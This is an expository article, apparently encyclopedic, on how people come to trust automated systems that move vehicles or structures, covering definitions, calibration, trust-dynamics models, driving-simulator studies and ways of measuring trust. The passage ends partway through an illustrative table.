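# Trust in automated systems that control safety-critical physical movement

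## What does it mean to trust a machine that moves people or structures?

Automated systems control many things that can kill people by moving wrongly or failing to move. Autopilots fly airliners, computers close storm surge barriers and route trains, powered devices damp the sway of tall buildings, and driverless cars carry passengers through cities. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have asked whether people trust machines like these in anything like the way they trust one another, and whether they trust them as much as the machines deserve.

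In 2025, Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo on a six-minute ride home from a party in Los Angeles. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) reports that a remote assistant tried repeatedly to wake Kasendar through the car's speakers, then called 911. Firefighters opened the door nearly an hour after the ride ended. Austin recorded 99 such 911 calls in Waymo's first nine months there.

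By falling asleep, Kasendar relied on the car about as fully as a passenger can. Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act. Trust is an attitude, and sleep does not establish it, because someone who falls asleep after a party may have great faith in the car or may simply be tired. Neither the sleep nor the attitude bears on the car's trustworthiness, which is how well it does what the passenger depends on it to do. One uneventful ride is poor evidence of trustworthiness, since human drivers also finish nearly all six-minute trips without a crash.

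It also matters what the passenger relies on the car to do. The car drove Kasendar, but it could not shake him awake as a taxi driver would have. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "trust them to do what?" Their paper is about trust between people at work, but later research on trust in machines draws heavily on it.

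### The definition, part by part

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to act, or the condition of being at risk. Lee and See distinguished these using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude that can lead to reliance, which is a behaviour.

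An operator may trust an automatic controller but not rely on it, because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. If trust were defined as reliance, both cases would count as distrust, and researchers could not test whether trust leads to reliance.

Mayer and colleagues place trust slightly later in the chain, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They also distinguish trust from acting on it, because being willing involves no risk in itself. In their model, people compare their trust with the risk they perceive and go ahead if the trust is greater. A passenger whose trust in driverless cars never changed might therefore take one on a dry afternoon and refuse it in a snowstorm.

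For Lee and See, an agent is a person or a piece of automation that acts on the world on someone's behalf. Mayer and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the truster must perceive the trusted party as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. A flood barrier falls somewhere between the weather and a colleague. It has no will of its own, but engineers designed it for a purpose and somebody chose the water level at which it closes, so the people it protects are relying on those decisions as well as on the steel.

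The definition mentions goals because the question of trust arises only when a person needs the agent for something. It mentions uncertainty because a passenger who understood everything the software did, and could foresee everything on the road, would not need trust. Real passengers are far from that position, and so to some extent are the engineers. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars keep encountering situations that they have no script to handle.

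Vulnerability means having something important to lose. Mayer and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished trust from confidence. Someone who trusts has considered the alternatives and accepted that things may go wrong, whereas someone who is confident has never thought of an alternative. Much everyday dependence on safety-critical machinery is probably confidence in Luhmann's sense, as with a storm surge barrier, which few of the people living behind it make a daily decision to rely on.

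### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that people use to decide how far to trust a machine. They match these to the three qualities that, in Mayer and colleagues' account, make one person trustworthy to another.

| Basis of trust in a machine | Counterpart between people | In a driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Performance: what the system does, now and in the past | Ability: skill within a particular domain | Its crash record, or how it handled last week's ride |
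| Process: how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation | Integrity: keeping to principles that the truster accepts | Whether the passenger can see why it slowed down |
| Purpose: why its makers built it | Benevolence: wanting to do the truster good, profit aside | Whether the company designed it to put passengers' safety first |

Performance and ability match closely. Process matches integrity less closely, since an algorithm can suit a situation without anyone following a principle. Purpose is the hardest to match. Lee and See describe it partly as the degree to which people use the automation as its designers intended, and partly as a perception that the trusted party is well disposed towards the truster. The first can be true without the second, because software might work exactly as its maker intended and still put the maker's schedule ahead of the passenger's comfort.

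A taxi company's profit motive complicates the comparison further, because Mayer and colleagues exclude that motive from benevolence. A passenger might reason that crashes would ruin the company, so its interests match the passenger's. That is a sensible reason to get in, but on Mayer and colleagues' account it supports cooperation without trust, because a passenger who is sure of the company's incentives feels little vulnerability. Under Lee and See's broader definition, the same passenger could count as trusting. Only experiments can settle how much beliefs about motive affect trust in real machines.

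Predictable behaviour is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Employees can predict what this boss will do, so they will not risk telling the truth. The equivalent for a machine would be a car that always brakes late at the same junction.

People seldom have good evidence for all three bases of trust, so they infer one from another. A passenger who watches a car yield to pedestrians may conclude that its software looks for them, and then that its makers cared about them. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences conflict with each other or with what the person sees. They also cite research on relationships between people in which trust based on several things was steadier than trust based on only one.

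### When trust and capability part company

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See show it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which is more trust than the system warrants, and points below it represent undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust.

A person's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in the situations that matter most. Lee and See also ask how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones (resolution), and whether it attaches to a particular function or moment (specificity). A driver with specific trust might let the car steer on an open motorway and take the wheel back at roadworks, while a driver who trusts the car as a whole has no reason to make that distinction.

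Parasuraman and Riley supplied the matching terms for behaviour in 1997. Misuse is overreliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automatic navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

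False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard is present on one occasion in 10,000, and a detector catches 99% of hazards but also goes off on 1% of safe occasions. In a million occasions, it will sound correctly 99 times and wrongly about 10,000 times. With roughly a hundred false alarms for each true one, it is reasonable for an operator to learn to ignore the detector, but the operator will then probably ignore the true alarms too.

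Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but not always. In a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See discuss, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Evidently, people who are generally ready to trust machines do not necessarily fail to watch them. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

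Designers and managers can also be at fault when they introduce automation without properly considering its effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do. Parasuraman and Riley call this "abuse" and argue that it can itself promote misuse and disuse.

### Control instead of advice

Much automation only provides information. A navigation app suggests a turn or a collision warning beeps, but nothing moves until a person acts. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for the field, excludes warning systems from driving automation because they neither perform part of the driving nor change the driver's role. When a system controls the movement itself, its mistakes take effect unless a person intervenes.

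Time is often short as well. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 60 metres in two seconds, and a driver who has been looking elsewhere must notice the problem, understand it and act within roughly that distance. Some systems leave much more time, but people do not always use it. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had a whole day to check their position by other means and did not. A device that damps a tower's sway has to respond within a single swing, which is too fast for a human supervisor to help, so people have to decide beforehand whether to trust it.

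Physical harm is also often permanent, which disrupts the usual way people learn whom to trust. In the model by Mayer and colleagues, people take a risk, see how it turns out, and revise their view of the other party before taking another. A user can learn this way from a bad film recommendation, but a crash can kill the person with the most direct evidence, leaving everyone else to learn from accident reports and statistics.

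People feel braking, turning and swaying in their bodies, which gives them vivid evidence of how a machine behaves, but mostly in ordinary conditions. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, describes a test ride in which the car obeyed stop signs, waited for pedestrians and chose a legal place to park. This counts in the car's favour, but it cannot show how the car behaves in a situation that comes up once in a million miles. A smooth ride may therefore lead a passenger to trust the car more than the evidence justifies.

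### Who is doing the trusting

A supervisor, such as a pilot with the autopilot engaged, can step in, and so keeps deciding whether to rely on the system. That decision may change from minute to minute and from one function to another. A passenger makes the decision only once, when getting in. The Waymo that Chuang rode in had a sign telling passengers not to touch the steering wheel, so even a rider who lost trust halfway would have had no safe way to take over.

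In cars, these roles are easy to confuse because a person in the same seat can have either one. SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 5, where the system can drive everywhere. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to act. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and never needs a person to take over. The usual example is a driverless taxi. The level applies to the feature in use, so a car can change level during a trip.

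SAE International assigns these roles according to how the system is designed, not how the person behaves. A driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, but a negligent one. In a summary chart, SAE (2022) tells users of support features that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the standard, offers a simpler test, under which anyone the system is designed to require attention from is still driving. By that test Kasendar was not driving, so the nap inconvenienced the fire department but was not misuse. The same nap behind the wheel of a partially automated car would have been the most dangerous kind of misuse.

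Bystanders never chose the system. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls between Waymo's cars and pedestrians and cyclists, as well as disruptions to emergency services. A cyclist is vulnerable to the car but has not agreed to be, so the definition by Mayer and colleagues, which stresses willingness, fits poorly. Lee and See's fits somewhat better, because a cyclist can hold an attitude about whether the car will let them get home safely. But the cyclist can avoid relying on the car only by staying off the road.

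That decision falls to the engineers and officials who approve the system. They rely more on test results and operating records than on how a ride feels, and the danger they accept falls largely on other people. The headline of Aere's (2026) report on Waymo's final approval to start service in San Diego, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reflects the position of residents who had no say. Approval can also come with new conditions. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reports that Texas moved to require licences and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders.

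Passengers rely on engineers and approving bodies, usually without knowing who they are. Lee and See note that people's trust in engineers rests more on the profession's training and regulation than on any individual's ability. If an approving body is careless, passengers can trust a machine too much without making any error they could have noticed.

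## How does trust form, and how does a failure change it?

Most people have some opinion of driverless cars before they ride in one. It may come from a general liking for machines, the news or a friend's account of a ride, and experience then strengthens or changes it. In 2015, Hoff and Bashir reviewed studies of trust in automation from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Jieun Lee summarises these layers in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

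Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general, and it varies with age, culture, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as how busy the person is, how dangerous the task seems and how confident the person feels. Learned trust is based on what the person knows about the system. People get some of this knowledge before they first use the system, from the maker's reputation or from similar machines, and the rest from using it.

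The layers can change at very different speeds. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) points out that situational trust can shift with anything that affects a person's surroundings or state of mind, even if the machine behaves as before. A passenger who was calm in a driverless car on Monday might be nervous on Tuesday with a baby in the back seat. Hoff and Bashir would call this a fall in situational trust, while Mayer and colleagues would say that only the perceived risk had changed. Someone asked "How much do you trust this car?" may well have both trust and perceived risk in mind, so researchers cannot always tell which one a rating measures.

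### Expectations before the first use

Personal characteristics are poor predictors of how much someone will trust a machine. Jieun Lee cites some surveys that found younger people keener on self-driving cars and others that found older people keener. The findings on gender also conflict.

The evidence on instructions is also mixed. In one study that Lee reviews, drivers who were told about an automated car's limitations beforehand trusted it less at first. In another, a detailed description led drivers to trust the car too much. What the instructions cover probably matters more than how long they are. A list of situations the system can't handle makes drivers cautious, while a long account of what the sensors can do may make them less so.

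Lee tested this with 56 drivers in a simulator of a partially automated car. All learned that the system might hand back control. Half also learned why, for example because heavy fog interfered with the sensors, and saw the warning they would get. The extra information made no measurable difference to their trust. Trust was higher after each of the four drives than after the initial instructions and short practice, but it changed little between the first drive and the third. Most of the gain therefore came within the first few minutes of ordinary use, as the drivers saw the car handle slow traffic, a patch of fog and a merging vehicle.

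### Learning to trust a pump

The founding experiments on trust in machines used a simulated factory that pasteurised milk or juice, so researchers could make equipment fail without hurting anyone. In Muir and Moray's version, milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that is too cool returns to the vat, and milk that is too hot burns and is wasted. The operator sets the heater by hand, and can set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

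Muir and Moray borrowed their hypothesis from research on trust between people. A person first notices that a partner behaves consistently (predictability), then concludes that the partner is reliable by nature (dependability), and finally trusts the partner in new situations (faith). Muir and Moray expected trust in a machine to grow in the same order. They varied the faults in the pump and its display, and after each session they asked people how much they trusted the pump and how they rated it on each of the three qualities.

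Their results, published in 1996, showed the reverse order. Faith best predicted people's overall trust at the start, then dependability, and finally predictability. This makes some sense, because newcomers have seen too little of a machine to know whether it is predictable and can only assume that it will work. Lee and See's three bases of trust draw heavily on this research. Faith corresponds roughly to purpose, dependability to process, and predictability to performance.

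Muir and Moray also found that people based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that did not affect the plant's output. If the same is true of cars, a jerky but harmless lane change could make passengers trust the company less.

Jieun Lee repeated the experiment at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, with a newly programmed plant and 12 male students, but did not reproduce the original finding (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021, *Revisiting human-machine trust*). Three students failed to keep enough milk in the vat, which shut the plant down, so Lee analysed the other nine. Dependability was the best predictor of trust from the first use of the automatic pump to the final run. On its own, it accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in trust between people. Faith accounted for 26% to 69%, and predicted trust no better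 at the start than later.

One possible explanation is that people had become more used to automation. The Tsukuba students left the pump on automatic about 64% of the time, compared with about 12% in the original experiment. But they may have done so because they found manual control hard. The two plants also differed, since Lee did not have all of the original settings. Some students also could not tell what was wrong with the pump when it failed.

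The wording of the questions is also a problem. Lee measured dependability by asking how far people could count on the pump to do its job, which is very close to asking how far they trusted it. A strong link between the two answers is therefore not surprising, and may be weak evidence of how trust develops. For the driving study, the thesis gives the same wording for the dependability and faith questions. Unless this is a misprint, that study cannot separate the two. In a third study, with engineering students, dependability again had the strongest link to trust at most stages, but faith had the strongest link among those who understood how all the parts of the plant worked.

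I would not rely much on either order, because both experiments were small and the statistics compare qualities that people rate almost the same. Both experiments do show that faults in a machine's display can damage trust. In Tsukuba, trust averaged 83 out of 100 when the pump's display was accurate and 75 when it wandered at random.

### An equation for losing and regaining trust

Lee and Moray wanted to know how trust changes from one trial to the next. In their 1992 experiment, people ran a simulated orange juice plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10 after every trial. Faults lowered trust, good performance raised it, and both effects lasted beyond the trial in which they began. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to the ratings. With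 its coefficients multiplied out, it is:

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.01302 P(t−1) + a(t)

- T is trust, from 1 to 10.
- F is the size of the fault. Codes 1 to 4 stand for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% between what the operator set and what the system delivered, and 0 means no fault.
- P is the plant's performance, from 0 to 100%.
- t is the current trial, and t−1 is the one before it.
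- a is random variation that the other terms do not explain.

The first term carries 57% of the previous trial's trust into the current one. Each one-step increase in a fault's code lowers trust by 0.74 points, and the 0.296 term restores some of that loss on the next trial.

This example uses invented numbers for faults and performance, and leaves out the random term. The plant has run at 80% without faults long enough for trust to settle at 9.11. A fault of size 3 then occurs for one trial, and performance falls to 60%.

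| Trial | Fault code | Performance | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0 | 80% | 9.11 |
| 1 | 3 | 60% | 5.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 80% | 8.29 |
| 3 | 0 | 80% | 8.64 |
| 4 | 0 | 80% | 8.84 |
| 5 | 0 | 80% | 8.96 |

On trial 1, the operator keeps 5.19 points of earlier trust (0.570 × 9.11), loses 2.22 to the fault, gains 3.72 from current performance and loses 1.04 through the term for past performance, which leaves trust at 5.65. On trial 2, the same steps give 3.22 + 0.89 + 4.96 − 0.78 = 8.29. The operator regains about three-quarters of the lost trust on trial 2, and the remaining gap then shrinks by 43% with each trial.

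If the fault continues but the operator learns to work around it and gets performance back to 80%, trust settles at about 6.0, well below where it started. If performance stays at 60%, trust falls to about 3.7. Lee and Moray saw something like the first case in their experiment, where trust began to recover while a fault was still present but did not return to its earlier level.

The equation describes only one experiment, and it gives a faultless plant running steadily at 90% a trust rating of 10.25 on a scale that stops at 10. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why the influences on trust should add up, and that the equation works only where faults and performance can be quantified. It also has no term for danger. Raeth and Reising added one in their version for fighter pilots and made past events affect trust for longer, but they based these changes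 on the literature and their own judgement and tested them on imaginary missions.

### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1994) compared operators' trust in the automation with their confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. Operators tended to hand over control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and to keep it when their self-confidence was greater.

Suppose the operator in the example above rates their self-confidence at 7. Before the fault, trust is 9.11, so the pump runs on automatic. The fault lowers trust to 5.65, and the operator switches to manual. One trial later, trust recovers to 8.29, so under the rule the operator switches back to automatic. An operator with a self-confidence of 5 would have left the pump on automatic throughout, despite the same loss of trust.

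The rule fits the data fairly well, but individual bias also matters. John Lee (1992) reports in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that trust, self-confidence and each person's own bias towards automatic or manual control together accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in people's use of three automatic controllers. These biases matched people's general attitudes to automation, so something like Hoff and Bashir's dispositional layer still affected their choices after many hours of practice. Lee also found that operators checked controllers more often when they distrusted them, so a loss of trust can change what people monitor before it changes how they act.

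*The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of work in which trust and self-confidence together affected people's decisions to switch on the automation, while the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task did not.

People may also be slower to return to a machine than to leave it. Victor Riley, whose experiments Raeth and Reising drew on, suggested that a pilot who can do a task by hand will switch the automation off quickly when it fails and turn it back on more slowly when it recovers. A researcher who judged trust only by whether the automation was on would then underestimate how quickly trust had recovered.

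### Failures in a moving car

Trust might not recover as easily on the road, because a failed car can kill its occupants, whereas a failed pump wastes juice. Two driving-simulator experiments at Ulm University in Germany, published in 2019, tested this with cars that drove themselves on a motorway but sometimes needed the driver to take over.

In the first experiment, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove and overtook other vehicles. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. Partway through, the car reached a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over. Average trust fell from about 5.5 to 5.3, then returned to 5.5 after the next stretch of automated driving.

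About half of the participants then experienced a malfunction, in which the car sounded a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. Their trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06. It rose to 5.74 after one more successful manoeuvre, and by the end of the series it did not differ significantly from that of participants whose car had not malfunctioned. A second takeover request near the end had a more lasting effect. Trust fell in both groups and was lower still at the final measurement, although the researchers measured it only once after the car resumed driving.

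The second experiment, with 47 people, tested whether an advance warning would help. Some participants were told that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop, and they experienced such a stop during practice. When the malfunction came, their trust fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.67. Among those told only that the car had a safe mode, trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered. The warning did not noticeably reduce initial trust, which is encouraging for companies that worry about scaring customers.

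These groups had only 11 or 12 people each, and the researchers tested the change in each group separately, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Which part of the preparation helped is also unclear. Jieun Lee's drivers in Tsukuba read about possible failures and showed no measurable benefit. The drivers in Ulm both read about a failure and experienced one, and the experience may account for most of their benefit.

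Lee's study supports the finding on recovery. On the third drive, the car gave five seconds' warning and then handed back control on a bend, either in sudden fog or because of a malfunction with no visible cause. Average trust was 65 out of 100 after the fog and 59 after the malfunction. After one more drive without problems, both groups averaged about 68, although Lee had expected that trust would not recover from a malfunction.

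None of these failures hurt anyone, however. The Ulm car stopped itself, the Tsukuba drivers took the wheel in time, and everyone knew they were in a laboratory. The experiments show that people forgive a failure that ends well, but not how they would feel about a car that had hit a cyclist.

### Do failures count for more than successes?

Many people believe that trust is gained slowly and lost quickly. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues as finding that failures lower trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raise it.

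The ratio of trust losses to gains is unreliable. The meta-analysis results that Kalluri reproduces are correlations, such as 0.60 between a robot's performance and people's trust in it. This means people tend to trust better robots more, but it isn't enough to calculate the ratio. Kalluri also gives two different sizes for the meta-analysis, 69 studies in one place and 142 in another.

Kalluri's own simulations of teams of people and robots gave ratios between 0.07 and 0.55, so gains in trust outweighed losses overall, even though the program made each failure count for more than each success. One reason not to treat these results as a guide to real people is that, in one scenario, the simulated people trusted an unreliable robot more than any other, although it had the lowest success rate.

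In the Ulm data, trust fell by 0.63 points after the malfunction. The group without a malfunction gained 0.84 points over seven manoeuvres, so one failure lowered trust by roughly as much as several successes raised it. But the first success after the malfunction raised trust by 0.68 points, slightly more than the malfunction had lowered it. The effect of a failure relative to a success therefore depends heavily on which successes one counts.

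Trust can reasonably fall much more after a reliable machine fails than it would rise after another success, so a large difference between the two does not prove that people overreact to failure. If someone has seen a machine succeed 19 times and fail once, they might judge it by its 95% success rate. Another success would raise that rate to 95.2%, while another failure would lower it to 90.5%, a change 19 times as large. If the machine had failed half the time, a success and a failure would change the rate equally. Whether trust ends up at the right level is a separate question.

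Some failures seem to damage trust more than others. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that people judge automation more harshly for failing at easy tasks than at difficult ones, presumably because a mistake on an easy task suggests that the machine can't be relied on for anything. Early errors also damage trust more, according to work that Jieun Lee reviews, because the user has little good experience to set against them. Repeated failures make trust harder to recover. Kalluri cites a 2023 study in which, after a robot had violated people's trust three times, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored their view of its trustworthiness.

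### Predicting a driver from second to second

A driver on the road may lose confidence and take the wheel within moments, so ratings collected after each trial miss much of what happens. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built a model that updates every second. It tracks a driver's trust, perceived risk and mental workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and predicts whether the driver will have the automation switched on.

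The equation for trust resembles a simpler version of Lee and Moray's:

T(k+1) = a T(k) + b d(k) + c

Here k is the current second and T is trust. The term d is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The number a sets how much trust carries over from one second to the next, b sets how strongly construction zones affect trust, and c allows it to drift over time. Perceived risk and workload have equations of the same form. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust is above a threshold, if perceived risk is below its own threshold, or if workload is above its own threshold. The model needs 12 numbers per driver, three for each of the three equations plus the three thresholds.

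Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model separately to each of 16 people who drove a simulated car through a city with construction zones. On average, trust fell in the zones while perceived risk and workload rose, and trust typically changed the slowest. For 13 of the 16 drivers, the model's output matched the automation's actual state (on or off) more than 80% of the time.

That result overstates the model's accuracy, because the model was fitted to the same data it was tested on. Two drivers for whom it scored 100% never crossed any of its thresholds, so guessing that they would carry on as they were would have been just as accurate. In a harder test, Jeevanandam and Jain took the seven drivers whom the model fitted best, fitted it to the first half of each drive and used it to predict the second half. It was right more than 80% of the time for four of them. For the other three, it was right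 67%, 41% and 36% of the time, the last two being worse than tossing a coin.

In the best case, after about five minutes of driving and seven ratings from one driver, the model predicted all three times that driver took over in the second half. A car that could do this reliably might warn an overtrusting driver earlier. But the simulated automation never made a mistake, so the model learned how drivers react to difficult roads and has no term for how their trust changes when the car fails.

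## How can trust be matched to what a machine can do?

A model that predicts when a driver will take the wheel does not show whether the driver is right to take it. That is a question of calibration. According to *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), which reports the Ulm experiments, calibration requires trust to match trustworthiness exactly, but the two have no common unit. Trust is usually measured as a questionnaire score, such as 5.5 out of 7, and trustworthiness as a failure rate, such as one crash in a million miles. No formula converts one into the other, so nobody can say whether trust in a car with that crash rate should be 5.5 or 6.5.

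Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to give trust scores a meaning by asking people to describe their trust in words. In two studies, 711 people rated their trust in facial recognition by the police and 227 rated their trust in payment by facial recognition. They also chose from seven phrases that ran from complete distrust to complete trust. Beltrão and colleagues used the answers to divide the scores into ranges, and treated complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust. But this method compares people's trust scores only with their own descriptions of their trust, not with how well the systems perform. If a system almost never fails, complete trust may match its performance better than moderate trust does.

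Another approach is to ask people to estimate the machine's performance directly. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) did this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), using software that judges whether a picture of a skin mark shows melanoma. Their 418 British participants each saw 15 of the software's predictions and rated each one from 0 to 100 for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Researchers can then compare the ratings with the software's actual accuracy.

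The method suits software that errs fairly often, but it would not work for a car that fails once in a million miles. That car is ten times as dangerous as one that fails once in ten million miles, yet nobody can express the difference between 99.9999% and 99.99999% with a slider.

### Questionnaires

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. By far the most common questionnaire is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements are negative, and many researchers reverse those ratings and average all 12 into a single score.

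Scores on the scale can reflect whether a system performs well or badly. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 validation study, tested this with 270 people in the United States, who each read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust in the good car was 1.6 standard deviations higher than trust in the bad one, so the average reader of the good version trusted the car more than roughly 95% of those who read the bad version. However, the readers only had to imagine the car. The scores also predicted whether people said they would follow the system, but the study didn't test whether they actually would.

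Jian and colleagues tested single words when developing the scale and did not report how they turned these into statements, according to reviewers for George Mason University's database of scales (2025). In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) found that the scale skews answers towards the positive end, and that at least 100 reports had used it unaltered. The skew does little harm when researchers compare two cars on the same scale, but it matters more for calibration because inflated scores make ordinary trust look like overtrust.

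Researchers also disagree about whether the 12 items measure one thing or two. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch an automated vehicle or a chatbot behave in a trustworthy or untrustworthy way, and found that the answers fitted two separate scores, trust and distrust, much better than one. Someone who is both impressed by a car and afraid of it might give 6 to every statement, which averages 4.3 after the reversal. Someone with no opinion who gives 4 to every statement averages 4.0. Their single scores are nearly the same, although the two people might behave very differently in the car.

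Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) suspect in *Trust in automated vehicles* that the second score is an artefact. People tend to answer negatively worded statements differently from positive ones whatever the subject, and this alone can make a single attitude look like two. The dispute is hard to settle with this questionnaire because all its distrust items are worded negatively and all its trust items positively.

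Answering twelve questions also takes time, so researchers usually ask them at the end of a drive. The answers then combine a frightening moment at a junction with half an hour of easy motorway driving. The 2025 validation study offers a three-item version that researchers can repeat more often.

### Interventions and glances

Researchers can check each decision a person makes against what the machine would have done, without converting between trust scores and failure rates, which gives behaviour a great advantage over questionnaires. Suppose a simulated car meets 100 difficult situations and would fail in 10 of them. One driver takes over in 9 of those 10 and in 5 of the other 90. Another takes over in 5 of the 10 and in 9 of the 90. Both intervene 14 times, but the first driver is much better at telling when the car would fail.

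On a real road this comparison is harder, because once a driver takes over, no one can find out whether the car would have coped. Interventions also measure reliance rather than trust. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation between them across people was quite low on average. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their use of it. A company that measured only trust would therefore overestimate how much an improvement changed its customers' behaviour.

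Drivers' glances are a useful measure of trust because recording them does not interrupt the drive. Walker and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust and how often they monitored an automated car. But a driver looking at the road may be daydreaming. In a partially automated car, drivers must watch the road however much they trust the system, so the cameras that some cars use to monitor drivers' attention are a poor measure of trust.

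### Signals from the body

Skin conductance and heart rate can change without the person deciding to report anything. Skin conductance rises when sweat glands become more active, and it responds quickly enough to register a brief scare. Heart rate must be observed for longer, according to *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025). In one experiment that the paper reviews, heart rate rose during worrying events, but the researchers could not establish how large a rise corresponded to a given level of perceived risk. The paper's own study found that facial emotion recognition did not detect when people felt unsafe, although the paper also describes an earlier experiment in which facial expressions differed between three driving styles and heart rate variability did not.

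A difference in physiological arousal does not by itself show that trust has failed. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave people high-risk or low-risk information about an automated vehicle, then recorded their heart rate and skin conductance during a drive. The high-risk group started out more aroused. The two groups' signals diverged when the vehicle began to make navigation errors, which the researchers interpreted as a momentary breach of trust, but it could equally have been surprise or annoyance. The groups' signals also differed through nearly all of a drive in which the vehicle made no errors.

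In *TRUCE-AV*, Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025) trained software to estimate trust from heart rate, gaze and facial expression. They recorded these signals while 31 people took two simulated drives of 11 to 12 minutes and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each event or quiet stretch, 17 ratings in all. The events included an ambulance in a tunnel, heavy rain with fog, a funny podcast and a sad one. The podcasts are a useful complication because a passenger's face may respond to them when the driving has not changed.

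Software that estimates trust from physiological signals might let a car detect within seconds that its passenger is uneasy. But the software learns to reproduce people's own ratings of their trust, so if those ratings are biased, its estimates will be too. Physiological signals interpreted this way therefore can't serve as an independent check on what people say.

### Right on average, wrong in particular

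Suppose trust and capability shared a scale from 0 to 100, and three drivers each tried three cars. The numbers are invented.

| Situations the car can handle | Driver A's trust | Driver B's trust | Driver C's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 68 | 30 |
| 70% | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 72 | 70 |

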